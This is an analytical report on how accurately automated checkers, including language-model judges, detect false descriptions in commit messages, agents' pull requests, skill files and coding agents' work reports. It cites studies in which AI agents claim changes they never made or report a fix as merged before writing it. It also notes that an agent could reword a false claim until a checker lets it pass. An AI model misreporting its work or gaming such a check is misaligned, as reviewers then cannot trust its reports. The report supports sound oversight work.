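Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge's verdicts with the reactions of Atlassian's developers, who had given 370 comments a thumbs-up and 187 a thumbs-down. With Gemini 3 and the tree-of-thoughts prompt, 67% of the comments HalluJudge accepted had a thumbs-up. They call this good alignment, but 66% of all the comments had a thumbs-up. The published rates imply that HalluJudge accepted about 65% of the comments developers liked and 63% of those they disliked. The direct prompt separated the two groups slightly better, with acceptance rates of 65% and 58%. Developers may dislike a comment that is true but trivial, so their reactions are a weak test of whether HalluJudge recognises false claims.

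## Precision when false descriptions are rare

On CodeFuse-CommitEval, 82% of gpt-oss-20B's warnings were correct. But 38% of the messages in that set were false, because Zhang and colleagues had added false messages to it. In a project with far fewer false descriptions, most of the model's warnings would be wrong, even if its error rates stayed the same.

### How the base rate enters

Suppose a checker with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* reads *N* descriptions, and the base rate is *b*. Then *bN* descriptions are false, and the checker flags *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are accurate, and it wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the right warnings by all the warnings gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

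precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With the swapped labels corrected, gpt-oss-20B has an *r* of about 0.80 and an *f* of about 0.11. The table applies these rates to 10,000 descriptions:

| Base rate | False descriptions flagged | Accurate descriptions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (CodeFuse-CommitEval) | 3,061 | 670 | 0.82 |
| 11% | 879 | 967 | 0.48 |
| 1.7% | 136 | 1,068 | 0.11 |

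The 11% is a lower bound for function documentation, from Xu and colleagues, who confirmed an inconsistency in 211 of 1,991 functions. The 1.7% comes from Gong and colleagues, whose scoring formula rated 406 of 23,247 agent pull requests as badly misaligned. Each figure is one detector's estimate for a different kind of text, not a count of false commit messages, so they give only a rough idea of the range. Gong and colleagues' rate also varied by agent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, which would put the precision of gpt-oss-20B between 0.03 and 0.41.

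Kiecker and colleagues measured how precision changes as inconsistent methods become rarer. They kept their 71 inconsistent methods and added more and more consistent ones, drawing 1,000 random subsets for each mix. Precision fell for all four checkers they plotted. When a tenth of the methods were inconsistent, CASCADE's precision was 0.39. The formula gives 0.38, based on CASCADE's recall of 21% and its false-alarm rate of 3.8% on all the consistent methods.

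Dividing right warnings by wrong ones gives a version that is easier to use:

right warnings / wrong warnings = (*r* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

The ratio *r*/*f* is how many times more likely a checker is to flag a false description than an accurate one. For gpt-oss-20B, the ratio is 7.4. At a base rate of 1.7%, there are 58 accurate descriptions for every false one, so a checker needs a ratio of 58 for half its warnings to be correct. If recall stays at 0.80, reaching that ratio means lowering the false-alarm rate from 11% to about 1.4%.

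### Reviewers' hours

If 1.7% of descriptions are false, a set of 23,247 pull requests would contain about 395 false descriptions. A checker with these rates would find 316 of them and miss 79. It would also flag nearly 2,500 accurate descriptions, making about 2,800 flags in total.

Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to judge each flagged function. At that rate, judging the 2,800 flags would take about 230 to 700 hours, or between 45 minutes and a little over two hours for each false description found. With a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, there would be only about 630 flags, which would take 53 to 158 hours to judge.

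Pull requests may take more or less time to check than functions. The slow cases were mostly those where the judges had to read other parts of the project. Confirming that a pull request contains no test file takes seconds, but checking a claim about behaviour across 30 files could take an hour.

Still, reading all 23,247 descriptions at the same pace would take roughly 1,900 to 5,800 hours. The checker would cut that work by 88% and flag four-fifths of the false descriptions. That might satisfy someone searching for them, but eight out of nine warnings would be wrong, which matters more to a reviewer who just wants to merge a change.

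### What developers tolerate

Microsoft and Google have published figures on false alarms from static analysis, which looks for problems in code without running it. In these figures, "false positive rate" means the share of warnings that are wrong (1 minus precision), not the *f* in the formula.

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, asked Microsoft developers for the highest rate of wrong warnings they would tolerate. Of the 375 who answered the survey, 90% would accept up to 5% wrong warnings, 47% up to 15%, and 24% up to 20%. A checker with a precision of 0.80 would therefore satisfy about a quarter of them.

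The survey measured stated preferences, and only 19% of the invited developers replied. Their answers also depended on the question. When they had to choose, 49.3% wanted fewer false alarms even if the tool missed real problems, and 50.7% wanted it to find more problems even with more false alarms. In another question, 55% said they were more willing to deal with false alarms that are easy to recognise than with those in critical code.

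*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google platform that posts warnings from many analysers as comments during code review. An "effective false positive" is any warning that Google's developers choose not to act on, even if it is correct. Google allows fewer than 10% of warnings at code review to be effective false positives, and essentially none for checks that stop a program from building.

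Tricorder uses buttons on each comment to monitor how useful its analysers are. An analyser's "not-useful rate" is the share of clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix" that are on "Not useful". An analyser goes on probation when its rate reaches 10%, and Google may switch it off if the rate exceeds 25%. In late 2014, the rate for the whole platform was typically around 5%.

That doesn't mean 95% of the warnings were right, because developers responded to very few of them. Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, but developers clicked "Please fix" on only 716 and "Not useful" on 48. Most of the others were about lines that the change didn't touch, so developers never saw them. Sadowski and colleagues also point out that a developer may ignore a bad warning, or fix a real problem without clicking anything. They regard the rate as a good signal of annoyance, and it probably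 is, but it can't be compared directly with precision figures from studies in which people examined every warning.

Even so, a checker with 89% false warnings far exceeds all of these limits. To meet a 10% limit at a base rate of 1.7%, gpt-oss-20B would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, or one false alarm for every 650 accurate descriptions. At a base rate of 11%, a false-alarm rate of about 1.1% would be enough.

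Developers might be a little more patient with warnings about descriptions than with warnings about code, because rewording a sentence is quick and can't break the program. Google doesn't count a wrong warning as an effective false positive if the developer makes the suggested fix anyway because it improves readability. A warning that leads an author to clarify a true but confusing description would be similar. Tricorder's DocComments analyser, which looks for errors in Java documentation comments, was on probation until its developer got the not-useful rate below 10%, so checks on text can meet that limit, at least when the errors are simple.

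### Trading recall for precision

Several changes can make a checker's warnings more reliable, but all of them also discard some correct warnings, so they improve precision only if *r*/*f* rises. The table gives the rates before and after such changes and the precision that the formula predicts at 1.7%. The groups come from different kinds of text and data, so results are comparable only within a group.

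| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | *r*/*f* | Precision at 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, asked for any inconsistency | 100% | 93% | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| DocPrism, which discards under-promises | 83% | 4.3% | 19 | 0.25 |
| At least one of four prompts gives a warning | 81% | 68% | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| At least three of four | 37% | 24% | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| All four | 10% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| CASCADE, any failed test | 59% | 38% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
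| CASCADE, with all its checks | 21% | 2.8% | 7.7 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-20B, basic prompt | 80% | 11% | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-20B, with two examples | 75% | 6.4% | 12 | 0.17 |

**Reporting fewer kinds of error** gives the largest improvement here, although part of it comes from DocPrism's separate questions. The 4.3% false-alarm rate is also based on only two false alarms among 46 consistent functions. In the larger test, DocPrism wrongly flagged 126 functions, at least 7% of the consistent ones. With the same recall, precision would then be about 0.17 at a base rate of 1.7%.

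The measured loss of recall is small, one function in six, but this figure excludes the omissions that DocPrism discards. Losing them could matter a lot for pull requests, since 22% of the mismatched descriptions that Gong and colleagues classified by hand understated the scope of the change.

Dropping one type of warning improves precision only if those warnings are wrong more often than the rest. For example, gpt-oss-20B has the most trouble with descriptions that misstate a change's purpose. If it stopped reporting them, it would lose 9.8% of its correct warnings, and its recall on CodeFuse-CommitEval would fall from 80% to 72%. Its precision would improve only if more than 9.8% of its false alarms were also about purpose, and Zhang and colleagues don't report that share.

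**Requiring two checkers to agree** would greatly improve precision if their mistakes were independent. Two checkers with gpt-oss-20B's error rates would then both flag 64% of the false descriptions but only 1.2% of the accurate ones. With 1.7% of descriptions false, precision would rise from 0.11 to 0.48. In practice, checkers tend to make mistakes on the same descriptions. When Kiecker and colleagues required all four of their prompts to agree, recall fell to 10% and precision was no better than with a single prompt.

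Combining two methods didn't help much either. Gong and colleagues paired their scoring formula with an embedding model and kept only the pull requests that both flagged. On their labelled sample, precision rose from 0.742 to 0.760 while recall fell from 0.548 to 0.452. These figures imply that adding the second method kept 82% of the correct warnings and 75% of the false ones, which is only slightly better than removing warnings at random.

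**Confirming by execution** has a much stronger effect. CASCADE's extra checks raised *r*/*f* about fivefold, but they also discarded nearly two-thirds of the inconsistencies that its tests had exposed. Its false-alarm rate was higher on the full set of consistent methods, however, and at that rate its precision would be only 0.09 if 1.7% of descriptions were inconsistent.

Running code takes time as well. In Christakis and Bird's survey, 57% of developers preferred a slower analysis with fewer false alarms, but nearly three-quarters wouldn't wait longer than a few minutes. Google expects analyses at code review to finish within 5 to 10 minutes. PatchGuru and Testora take roughly 9 to 12 minutes per pull request, so they might fit better into an overnight run.

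**Flagging only high-confidence cases** requires some measure of confidence. The two worked examples had a similar effect on gpt-oss-20B by making it more lenient, and its *r*/*f* was then the highest of any model and prompt in the test. On the 23,247 pull requests, it would raise about 1,760 flags instead of 2,800 and find 295 false descriptions instead of 316. The reduction in flags is worth missing 21 more false descriptions, but five out of six flags would still be wrong.

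A team could go further and accept a warning only if the model repeats it every time. Zhang and colleagues collected repeated answers, but they set the temperature (the setting for randomness) to 0. A model gives nearly the same answer each time at that setting, so their repeated answers are little evidence of how sure a model is.

### Whether benchmark rates carry over

All these calculations assume that a checker's *r* and *f* will be the same on real descriptions as on the test data, but they may well differ.

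C4RLLaMA is the clearest example of precision on natural pairs falling below what results on constructed pairs predict. Its recall and false-alarm rate on constructed pairs predict a precision of about 0.5 at a base rate of 11%, but its precision on natural pairs was 0.08 because it flagged every function.

Pull-request descriptions are also longer than the messages in CodeFuse-CommitEval, and each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently, it would flag 1% of accurate descriptions with one claim and 9.6% of those with ten. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1.4% for ten claims, it could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 700.

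Some evidence points in the other direction. In the nine current projects for which Kiecker and colleagues published counts, CASCADE's false-alarm rate was about 0.6%, compared with 3.8% on their test set. But those counts leave out the projects where CASCADE had no confirmed inconsistencies. Recall may also have fallen, for instance if more tests failed to compile. Real errors could also be easier to find than artificial ones, as when an agent claims to have added tests but commits no test file.

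Errors in measured recall affect precision much less than errors in the false-alarm rate or the base rate. If gpt-oss-20B caught every false description, its precision at a base rate of 1.7% would rise only from 0.11 to 0.14. For half its warnings to be right, either its real false-alarm rate would have to be about an eighth of the measured one, or about 12% of descriptions would have to be false. A base rate of 12% is possible under a broader definition of "false", since the 1.7% leaves out partly aligned descriptions. But the extra cases would be subtler, and a checker would probably catch a smaller share of them.

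## Auditing descriptions written by AI

A team that receives thousands of AI-written descriptions could use a checker in three ways: to block a description until its author corrects it, to select descriptions for human review, or to estimate how many are false. Each use needs a different kind of accuracy. A checker that blocks descriptions can miss many false ones, but its warnings have to be right almost every time because a false alarm stops correct work. When a checker selects descriptions for review, a person can dismiss the false alarms, but probably nobody will look at the false descriptions it misses. An estimate can still be useful if the checker makes many errors of both kinds, as long as somebody has measured how often it makes them.

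### One checker in three uses

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, tested a checker on *skills*, packages of instructions and code that teach an AI agent to do a task. Users and agents rely on a skill's description file to know what the code will do. Skill descriptions aren't change descriptions, and the study doesn't separate AI-written descriptions from human-written ones. But two reviewers judged all 4,556 skills, so all the checker's errors can be counted.

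The checker, SkillScope, looks for undisclosed behaviour that matters for security. In the paper's main example, the description covers reading some files and running a fixed analysis, but the code also reads a secret key and sends it to an outside server. SkillScope first uses program analysis to find operations of this kind and trace which ones feed into others. GPT-5 then compares the result with the description, using a list of 11 kinds of behaviour. Everything SkillScope reports is an under-promise, the type that DocPrism discards. To avoid too many warnings, SkillScope ignores details that fall within the described behaviour, such as the name of the file where a promised report is saved.

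SkillScope flagged 487 skills. The reviewers confirmed 413 of these and found 15 inconsistent skills that it had missed. That gives a precision of 0.85, a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, which would have different consequences in each use:

- As a **block**, it would have stopped 74 skills whose descriptions were fine, about one in 56. Google allows essentially no false alarms for checks that stop a build, so this is probably too many.
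- As a **filter for reviewers**, it would have cut the reading from 4,556 skills to 487 and still found nearly all the inconsistent ones.
- As an **estimate**, its flag rate of 10.7% was close to the 9.4% that the reviewers found.

GPT-5 did worse without the program analysis and the list. On 300 randomly chosen skills, its precision was 0.66 and its recall 82%.

The reviewers' labels may be less reliable than they look. Each reviewer spent about nine working days, or roughly a minute per skill, while Xu and colleagues spent 5 to 15 minutes on a single flagged function. The final labels also matched SkillScope's on all 1,106 skills whose descriptions it had classed as merely less detailed than the code, which is surprising because the reviewers couldn't see its answers. Both the tool and the reviewers may have missed some well-hidden behaviour.

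### The largest test on agents' pull requests

For AI-written change descriptions, the largest test is the one by Gong and colleagues, who scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and has three parts:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

*Scope* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. *File types* measures whether the changed files include the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. *Task type* measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. *File types* has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence.

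A pull request counts as badly misaligned if it scores below 0.61. Only the file-type part of the score has enough weight to cause this by itself. If a description promises tests, the diff has none and the file-type part falls to 0, the score can be at most 0.60, so the pull request is flagged. A complete failure on either of the other parts still leaves up to 0.70, so the description can pass. A description that says 5 retries when the code has 3 would not lower any part of the score.

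The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. On the 600 pull requests that the annotators labelled, it had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. Gong and colleagues don't give the counts behind these ratios, but 23 right flags out of 31, and 42 misaligned descriptions in all, reproduce them exactly:

| | Misaligned | Aligned or partially aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 23 | 8 |
| **Not flagged** | 19 | 550 |

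The precision of 0.742 is based on 31 flags. Gong and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on labelled data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses the threshold on part of the data, gave nearly the same threshold each time.

An embedding model flagged 60% of all the pull requests. On the labelled sample, it found 33 of the 42 misaligned descriptions, but its precision was only 0.083, compared with 0.07 for picking pull requests at random. This is a reason to doubt the conclusion of *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) that agents' descriptions generally fit their diffs, because the paper infers this from high similarity scores.

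Of the 432 descriptions that the annotators sorted by type, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% understated the scope, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Claims of unmade changes made up 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's cases, while understated scope made up 52.8% of Cursor's.

These shares partly reflect how Gong and colleagues found the cases. Of the 974 pull requests they examined, 374 were included because the score had flagged them, and the score is designed to detect tests or documentation that the description promises but the diff lacks. A description that names the right files but misstates what the code does would rarely end up in such a set.

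### Why flagged pull requests are merged less often

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from one agent, so it doesn't show that maintainers rejected the work because the description was false. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers accepted only about eight of those (3.4%). Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged pull requests and 83% for the others, which shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20.

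Failed work could explain much of the remaining link between false descriptions and rejection. Suppose an agent opens a pull request, announces a fix and then stops before committing any code. The description is false, but the pull request is rejected because there is nothing to merge. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, which suggests that this happens. They found that the link persists after adjusting for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, but they didn't adjust for whether the code worked. They also say that their study can't establish causes.

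Among merged pull requests, the flagged ones took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. The breakdown by agent leaves out three of the 115 flagged ones, and the rest average about 34 hours, so a few slow cases seem to account for much of the difference. Gong and colleagues describe the extra 40 hours per pull request as wasted, but a pull request can wait for days without anyone working on it.

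### From a flag rate to a true rate

The 1.7% is a flag rate, not a base rate. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the expected flag rate is *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*). Solving for *b* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two researchers published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

*b* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend correcting the rates measured by language models that act as judges. They also show that false alarms make the uncorrected rate too high when what the judge is counting is rare, and missed cases make it too low when it is common.

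The skills study allows a real trial of the correction, because the right answer is known. Suppose the reviewers had labelled only the 300 random skills. On these, SkillScope found 36 of 38 inconsistent skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 262, so *r* is 94.7% and *f* is 1.9%. Its flag rate on all 4,556 skills was 10.7%. The correction then gives:

*b* = (10.7% − 1.9%) / (94.7% − 1.9%) ≈ 9.5%

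The full review found 9.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the margin of error is about 2 percentage points by the variance formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues give. That is still half the margin for the 300 labels alone, which would have given an estimate of 12.7% because the sample happened to contain more inconsistent skills than usual.

The same method fails on the pull requests. The score wrongly flagged 8 of 558 descriptions, so *f* is 1.4%, and the correction turns the flag rate of 1.7% into a base rate of 0.6%. Two more false alarms would have pushed *f* above the flag rate and made the estimated base rate negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this as a known limitation of the method. The embedding model's rates give a worse result, a base rate of about −40%. Its *r* and *f* are only 13 percentage points apart, and dividing by such a small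 difference makes the correction unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains.

The same labels can also be used to estimate how many descriptions are misaligned overall. Of the 569 labelled descriptions that the score didn't flag, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If that share held for all 22,841 unflagged pull requests, about 763 of them would have misaligned descriptions. Adding the roughly 301 of the 406 flagged descriptions that were correctly flagged gives about 1,064, or 4.6% of all pull requests.

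One set of labels gives both 0.6% and 4.6% because the 600 pull requests weren't a simple random sample. Gong and colleagues stratified them by agent, task type and score, drawing examples from each group. The score flagged 5.2% of the sample but only 1.7% of all the pull requests. The extra low-scoring pull requests distort *r* and *f*, which makes the 0.6% hard to believe. A rate of 0.6% would also mean only about 136 misaligned descriptions altogether, fewer than half the number that the score appears to have found.

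The 4.6% figure is more plausible because it treats flagged and unflagged pull requests separately. But 3.3% is too high if the unflagged part of the sample also contains too many borderline scores or too much work by error-prone agents. The 1.7% figure may well be too low, but nobody can calculate the right one without knowing how likely each pull request was to enter the sample.

A study's definition of an inaccurate description matters at least as much as its sampling. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports in which agents told users what they had done, and found that 37% contained a false or unsupported claim. One agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request that had been merged an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Yang, He and colleagues counted any report with at least one such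 claim, while Gong and colleagues counted only descriptions that were badly misaligned as a whole, so the 37% and the 1.7% don't contradict each other.

### Designing the sample

To estimate how many descriptions are false, a team needs people to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. It can then weight each result by the size of its group:

*b* = flag rate × share false among the flagged + (1 − flag rate) × share false among the unflagged

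Without the second sample, the missed cases can't be found, but it is easy to skip because checking descriptions that already look fine feels like a waste of time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge with a recall of about 20% that flagged nothing in one test, and concludes that such a result can't put an upper limit on the true rate.

The checker reduces human work only if its recall is high. Suppose people label 200 flagged and 800 unflagged descriptions. If the checker has SkillScope's error rates, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 descriptions chosen without a checker. If it has the error rates from the pull-request sample, the margin is about 1.2 points instead of 1.3. Most false descriptions are then unflagged, so the flags do little to help people find them.

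A more flexible design samples suspicious items more often and corrects for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score. If one item is ten times as likely to be selected as another, its label gets a tenth of the weight, so the oversampling doesn't bias the result. The same could work for pull requests, with a checker's score affecting only how likely each description is to reach a human.

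Pinterest uses a language model to assign the labels and compares its labels with those of human reviewers. Its rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once *f* reaches 10% of the measured rate. On the pull requests, *f* was about 80% of the measured rate.

### Whether a model can check a model

Suppose an agent misreads a line of code and writes that a failed upload closes the connection. If the checker misreads the line in the same way, it will accept the claim. The checker would then have its lowest recall on the mistakes that AI authors make, and a test with planted errors would overstate its recall.

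Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

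Adding more judges therefore helps less than it seems. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one item in the whole test. Unanimous approval by several models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although neither result concerns change descriptions.

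*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares a model reviewing its own work with a different reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Song warns that the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete.

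Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used the models' own mistakes, though in solutions to programming problems and not in descriptions. The reviewer could read and rewrite a solution but not run it. The table gives the share of solutions that passed the tests:

| Who wrote the solution | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
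| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired many of its own errors, so a model can catch at least some of its own mistakes. But when it checked Claude's solutions, it broke 13 that worked and fixed only three. On this evidence, choosing a capable checker matters more than choosing one from a different company. Because the results depend so much on which checker is paired with which agent, a team should measure *r* and *f* separately for each agent whose descriptions it audits.

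A checker also has to read the description in order to judge it, so persuasive wording may influence its verdict.

Evidence from outside the description should reduce these problems. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of the commands the agent ran and their results. It uses GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than those in most of the tests described so far. On 2,356 claims, it had 91% precision and 87% recall. The same model reached 79% precision and 60% recall with the same records and a one-sentence prompt, so careful instructions still helped with the newer model.

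These are some of the best results on text that AI agents wrote in real use, but they are measured per claim. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the sound claims, and the reports had about six claims each. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 12% of reports whose claims were all sound. Yang and colleagues also caution that their human labels may share errors with the detector.

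An ordinary program is a better choice than a model for checking simple facts, such as whether a diff contains a test file. *VeeReview* (2026) uses a model to judge whether agents' pull requests show evidence of testing. In 21 of the 77 cases where the model wrote in its explanation that the agent had added no test, the diff contained a test file.

### Checks in everyday use

No company appears to have published both the accuracy and the cost per item of a check it runs on pull-request descriptions. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested the closest system, HalluJudge, at Atlassian, but it checks AI-written review comments. They write that adding it to the review system could protect developers from false comments, so the published results come from a trial rather than daily use. Pinterest's system has run every day for over a year, but on a different kind of content.

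Pinterest keeps measurement separate from enforcement, which is a useful precedent. The models that help it remove content influence which items are sampled, but they never label them. If a software team used the same checker to block descriptions and to count false ones, the flag rate would fall as agents learned to satisfy the checker, whether or not the descriptions had become more accurate.

Blocking has a particular weakness when the author is an AI agent, because the agent can reword a false claim until one version passes. If a checker with 80% recall judged each version independently, a false claim would have a 49% chance of passing within three attempts. A false alarm does little harm, since the agent can rewrite the text in seconds.

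The model's fees would be a minor expense in producing an estimate. At 1.4 cents per item, the highest price in the Atlassian trial, checking all 23,247 pull requests would cost about $325, although long descriptions and large diffs would raise that. Labelling 1,000 of them by hand, at 5 to 15 minutes each, would take 83 to 250 hours.
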